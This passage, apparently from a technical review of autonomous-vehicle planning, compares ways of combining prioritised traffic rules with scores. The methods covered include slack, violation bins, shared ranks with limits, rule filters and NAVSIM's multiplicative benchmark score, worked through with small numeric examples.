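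But with this version, choosing at random can give the best result. In one of their examples, two routes lead to the goal. The upper route has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the lower route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, software that always takes the same route has to take the upper one. Taking the lower route 30% of the time is better, because it reduces the average second cost to 0.7 while keeping the average first cost at 0.3, within the slack.

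If the first cost were a traffic violation, the car would fully break the more important rule on three trips in ten. The guarantee covers only the average over many trips, and few regulators would accept a car that decides at random whether to break a rule. Miura and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed choice can be useful when people need to interpret the software's behaviour. But finding the best fixed choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

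Slack also works with partial priorities. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) uses a model in which some objectives have no order between them and each priority link has its own slack. A rulebook like this could allow the side score to worsen slightly for the sake of clearance but not at all for comfort. A reader would then have to check the slack on every link as well as the order.

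### Scores sorted into bins

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* replaces each violation score with the number of the bin it falls into. Bin 0 contains only scores of exactly zero, each later bin covers scores up to a higher boundary, and the last bin has no upper limit. The planner then compares the bin numbers in strict priority order. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might fall in the same bin, while exceeding it by 10 km/h might fall several bins higher.

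Halder's main example is a car behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions comes first, then progress, then staying in the lane. The collision rule has one bin above zero, the progress rule six and the lane-keeping rule three.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane keeping | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
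| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e: keeps to the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The last column combines the bins into a single number that preserves the strict order. This number is 32 times the collision bin, plus 4 times the progress bin, plus the lane-keeping bin, and the best trajectory has the lowest number. An engineer can convert the number back into bins to see which rule decided the comparison.

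Binning allows a trade-off whenever two scores share a bin. Trajectory c makes slightly more progress than trajectory a, so a strict order on the original scores ranks c higher. But their progress scores fall in the same bin, so the ranking depends on lane keeping, and trajectory a ranks higher because it gives up a little progress to stay closer to its lane.

This method can't produce a cycle, because each trajectory has a fixed list of bin numbers. It also limits the loss on the top rule, because the chosen trajectory is always in the best achievable bin. Its score on that rule therefore exceeds the lowest achievable score by less than the bin's width, unless the bin is the last one, which has no upper limit. The loss on lower rules has no such limit. In one test problem, the binned planner broke the second rule more than the exact order would have, which let it obey a third rule that the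 exact order would have broken.

These bins would not change the choice between P and Q. P's side score is exactly zero and Q's is not, so Q falls in a worse bin however slight its crossing, and P is still chosen. Bins remove the sensitivity to small differences among trajectories that all break a rule, but they still separate a score of zero from even the smallest violation. For Q to be chosen, the designer would have to add a tolerance to the side rule so that a slight crossing scores zero.

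The boundaries between bins create further jumps. With boundaries at every tenth, 0.099 and 0.101 fall in different bins, while 0.101 and 0.199 share one. The top bin has no upper limit, so it hides differences between severe breaches. If it starts at 30 km/h above the speed limit, driving 35 km/h over the limit counts the same as driving 80 km/h over.

In their driving tests, Halder and colleagues used only two bins for the collision rule, obeyed and broken, so the rule does not reward the planner for braking before an unavoidable collision. They note that other bins are possible, and a few bins for impact speed would reward such braking.

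Halder and colleagues treated any departure from the exact order as an error and measured it in 10,000 small artificial problems. In each problem, eight ranked rules pushed a single number up or down over eight steps. Binning caused far less extra violation as the total number of bins rose from 8 to 160. In the problem they examined most closely, giving each rule the same number of bins worked best once there were at least 40 bins in total.

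A designer who wants trade-offs would interpret this result differently, because finer bins bring back the strict order, which allows no trade-offs. The right bin width depends on how large a difference people consider important, which these tests did not examine.

The planner used 12 rules to choose trajectories in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Two rules, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, had yes/no scores, and the other ten each had 31 bins for scores above zero. Halder and colleagues compared the planner with one that optimised the same binned rules one at a time, from highest priority to lowest, while holding each earlier score at its best value.

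The planner that worked through the rules in turn failed to find a trajectory in 51.3% of the scenarios because it generated random samples and discarded every one that did not match the earlier scores. When both planners found trajectories, the trajectories were nearly identical in quality. The planner with the combined number took 0.38 seconds on average, which is much faster than the other planner's 4.9 seconds but still almost twice the 0.2-second interval between plans in these tests.

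Each of the ten rules has 31 bins, with 30 boundaries above zero. The boundaries are evenly spaced, so one number per rule, the score at which the last bin begins, determines all of them. That leaves ten numbers to inspect, which Halder and colleagues publish in their source code. They say that designers have to tune these numbers because the rules measure such different things. Anyone checking the priority order also needs to check the numbers, since they determine when a higher-priority rule stops mattering.

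The planner also allows a trade-off within each rule between the size of a breach and how long it lasts. For a breach of constant size, the violation score is roughly the size plus a weight times the share of the planning period that the breach lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can leave its lane by 1 metre for 20% of the period or by 0.8 metres for 60%. With a weight of 2, the scores are 1.4 and 2, so the 1-metre departure is better. With a weight of 0.2, they are 1.04 and 0.92, so the 0.8-metre departure is better.

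A combination of this kind seems necessary. In one simulated scenario, the car had to leave its lane to make way for an ambulance. It drove off the road and never came back when its lane-keeping score was based only on time, but with the combined score it moved aside and quickly returned.

### Trade-offs within a rank

Rules can also trade off against each other when they share a rank, as in Censi's aggregation operation. Xiao and colleagues, who use the worst score in each rank, compare trajectories as follows:

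1. Find the highest-ranked rule that each trajectory breaks. If the two rules have different ranks, the trajectory whose broken rule ranks lower is better.
2. If the ranks are the same, take each trajectory's largest violation score among the rules in that rank. The trajectory with the smaller one is better.
3. If those scores are equal, the two versions of the method differ. In the conference paper, Xiao and colleagues declare a tie. In the longer paper, Xiao and colleagues move down to the lower-ranked rules and repeat the comparison.

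The difference matters when exact ties are common. Suppose two trajectories break the speed limit by the same amount, and one also breaks a lower-ranked rule by giving a rough ride. They are equivalent under the conference version, but the smoother one ranks higher under the later version. The later version adds that continuous scores will rarely be equal in practice, which also means that lower ranks will rarely matter once both trajectories break a rule in the same higher rank.

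If the correct-side and clearance rules share a rank, P's worst score is 0.8 and Q's is 0.05, so Q wins. R's worst score is 0.05 and S's is 0.8, so R wins. The method therefore matches the likely human choice in both cases without a tolerance, and there is no jump when Q first touches the centre line.

It does less well when a trajectory breaks several rules. Suppose T scores 0.5 on both rules, while U scores 0.52 on the side rule and leaves full clearance, so it scores 0 on the other. T wins because its worst score is slightly lower, even though U is nearly as good on one rule and far better on the other. A sum with equal weights would favour U, whose total is 0.52 compared with 1 for T.

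When rules share a rank, the scales of their scores also matter. Doubling every score on a rule can then reverse a choice, which can't happen in a strict order with one rule per rank, where only the order of the scores matters. With Xiao's clearance formula, a shortfall of 1 metre scores 0.25 if the gap required at top speed is 4 metres and 0.5 if it is 2 metres. If a speeding violation in the same rank scores 0.4, the clearance breach is the lesser fault in the first case and the greater in the second. The scaling constants therefore affect how rules in the same rank trade off against each other, but the list of priorities doesn't show this.

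The planner in these papers makes trade-offs differently from the judge. Once it has found a set of ranks it has to relax, it minimises a weighted sum of the squared relaxations in all of them, together with the control effort and the distance from the intended path. Higher ranks get larger weights. The weights therefore determine how far the car breaks each rule that the ranks allow it to break.

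If the planner relaxes two ranks at once, it can allow a slightly larger breach in the higher rank in exchange for a much smaller one in the lower. The judge would not allow that exchange, so it could fail the planner's best trajectory. Neither behaviour is obviously wrong, but a reader who knew only the priorities would not expect the planner and the judge to give different results.

A designer can combine a shared rank with a fixed limit. Suppose the higher rank contains only the amount by which the side score exceeds 0.3, and the rank below it contains 6 times the full side score plus 3 times the clearance score. These weights come from the earlier logistic regression example, where P's total was 2.4. The table shows what happens as Q crosses further into the oncoming lane.

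| Q's side score | Excess over 0.3 | Q's weighted sum | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | Q |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 | Q |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.1 | P |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | P |

In the third row, the weighted sum alone would favour Q, but only Q exceeds the limit. Below the limit, the car no longer crosses the line for a negligible gain. A crossing of 0.09 adds 0.54 to the weighted sum, so the clearance score has to fall by more than 0.18 to justify it. There is still a jump at 0.3, but slight crossings are now traded off sensibly against clearance, and the limit can be set where people agree that a car shouldn't go.

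An algorithm could learn the two weights in the lower rank from people's choices, while a regulator set the limit. As with the learned clearance rules that Censi and colleagues proposed, bad data could not make the car choose a trajectory beyond the limit when one within it was available.

The algorithm has to keep both weights positive, or it could learn to reward a violation, as can happen with speeding. It should also learn mainly from pairs that the higher rank leaves undecided, because changing the weights can't affect the model's answer on the others. These pairs may be only a small part of a dataset, and a limit that decides many comparisons leaves fewer of them to learn from.

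A person inspecting this model can check the limit directly and work out the trade-off from the two weights. If a neural network supplies the lower-ranked score, the model is harder to check because, although the limit still holds, nobody can tell from the rulebook what the car will do within it.

### Fixed rules around a score

The simplest way to combine rules with a score is to remove every option that breaks a rule and then choose the highest-scoring option that remains. Manas and colleagues describe a planner that switches between driving states such as lane keeping, turning and yielding. It looks up the traffic rules that apply to the scene and removes any manoeuvre that would violate them. In a no-passing zone, for instance, it disables lane changes for overtaking. Any model, including a learned one, can then score the remaining manoeuvres.

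As long as the car recognises the zone, it will never choose to overtake there. But if a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, the car has to wait behind it, as with any list of prohibitions. A better score cannot help, because the filter has already removed the other options.

Another system in the same survey uses a language model to interpret the relevant traffic laws. It separates binding laws from advisory guidelines and explains its decision in words. This approach is more flexible, but Manas and colleagues call it experimental. Because a learned model decides which rules are strict, the guarantee is only as reliable as its interpretation of the law. DriveJudge raises a similar concern because it selects which benchmark rules to apply, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to keep some rules outside its control.

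Benchmarks often use multiplication instead of a filter. The NAVSIM score described earlier, EPDMS, has the form

score = collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × average.

The next table applies the formula to four invented trajectories. To keep the sums simple, the average gives equal weight to its five measures: time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort.

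| Trajectory | Product of the first four factors | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind a stopped van: 0.2 for progress, 1 for the rest | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Passes the van: 0 for lane keeping, 1 for the rest | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Runs a red light: 1 for everything in the average | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs a red light and hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first two trajectories show the trade-off within the average. Waiting loses 0.8 on progress and passing loses 1 on lane keeping, so waiting scores slightly higher. With more weight on progress, passing would score higher. Running the red light scores zero, however well the car does on comfort, progress or anything else.

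Chang and colleagues include NAVSIM among the benchmarks whose weights "fail to capture explicit priority relations among objectives". This criticism is only partly fair, because NAVSIM's multipliers do give some failures priority over everything in the average. But the formula doesn't rank those failures against each other. It gives the last two trajectories the same score even though one of them hits a pedestrian, while a rulebook would easily rank them.

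This matters little for a benchmark that only needs to penalise bad driving, but a planner may have to choose between two trajectories that both score zero. A designer could soften a multiplier by giving minor failures a factor of 0.5, but this would weaken the guarantee. A trajectory with such a failure and a perfect average would score 0.5 and beat a faultless one with an average of 0.4.

Fixed rules can also check a plan after the planner has chosen it. Halder and colleagues place their minimum-violation planner in a sequence that includes such a check. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If it fails, another program may try to repair the result. The minimum-violation planner runs only if that fails too, and it chooses which rules to break. Because this planner breaks rules deliberately, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated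 checker approve its plan. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

This sequence allows trade-offs only when no lawful trajectory is available, so the car can't break a rule merely for comfort. The approval step is harder to specify, and the paper concentrates on the minimum-violation planner. An automated checker needs its own standard for deciding which violations to accept. A human operator would have little time to decide, since each plan in the driving tests covered only three seconds.

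In the Motional test car that Kenny and colleagues described in 2024, rule-based systems could override a learned planner. When the planner chose trajectories that would have hit a cyclist, those systems stopped the car. This prevented a collision, but anyone watching only the car's movements would have missed the planner's fault. The safety driver noticed it because the display showed almost no sign that the planner had taken the cyclist into account.
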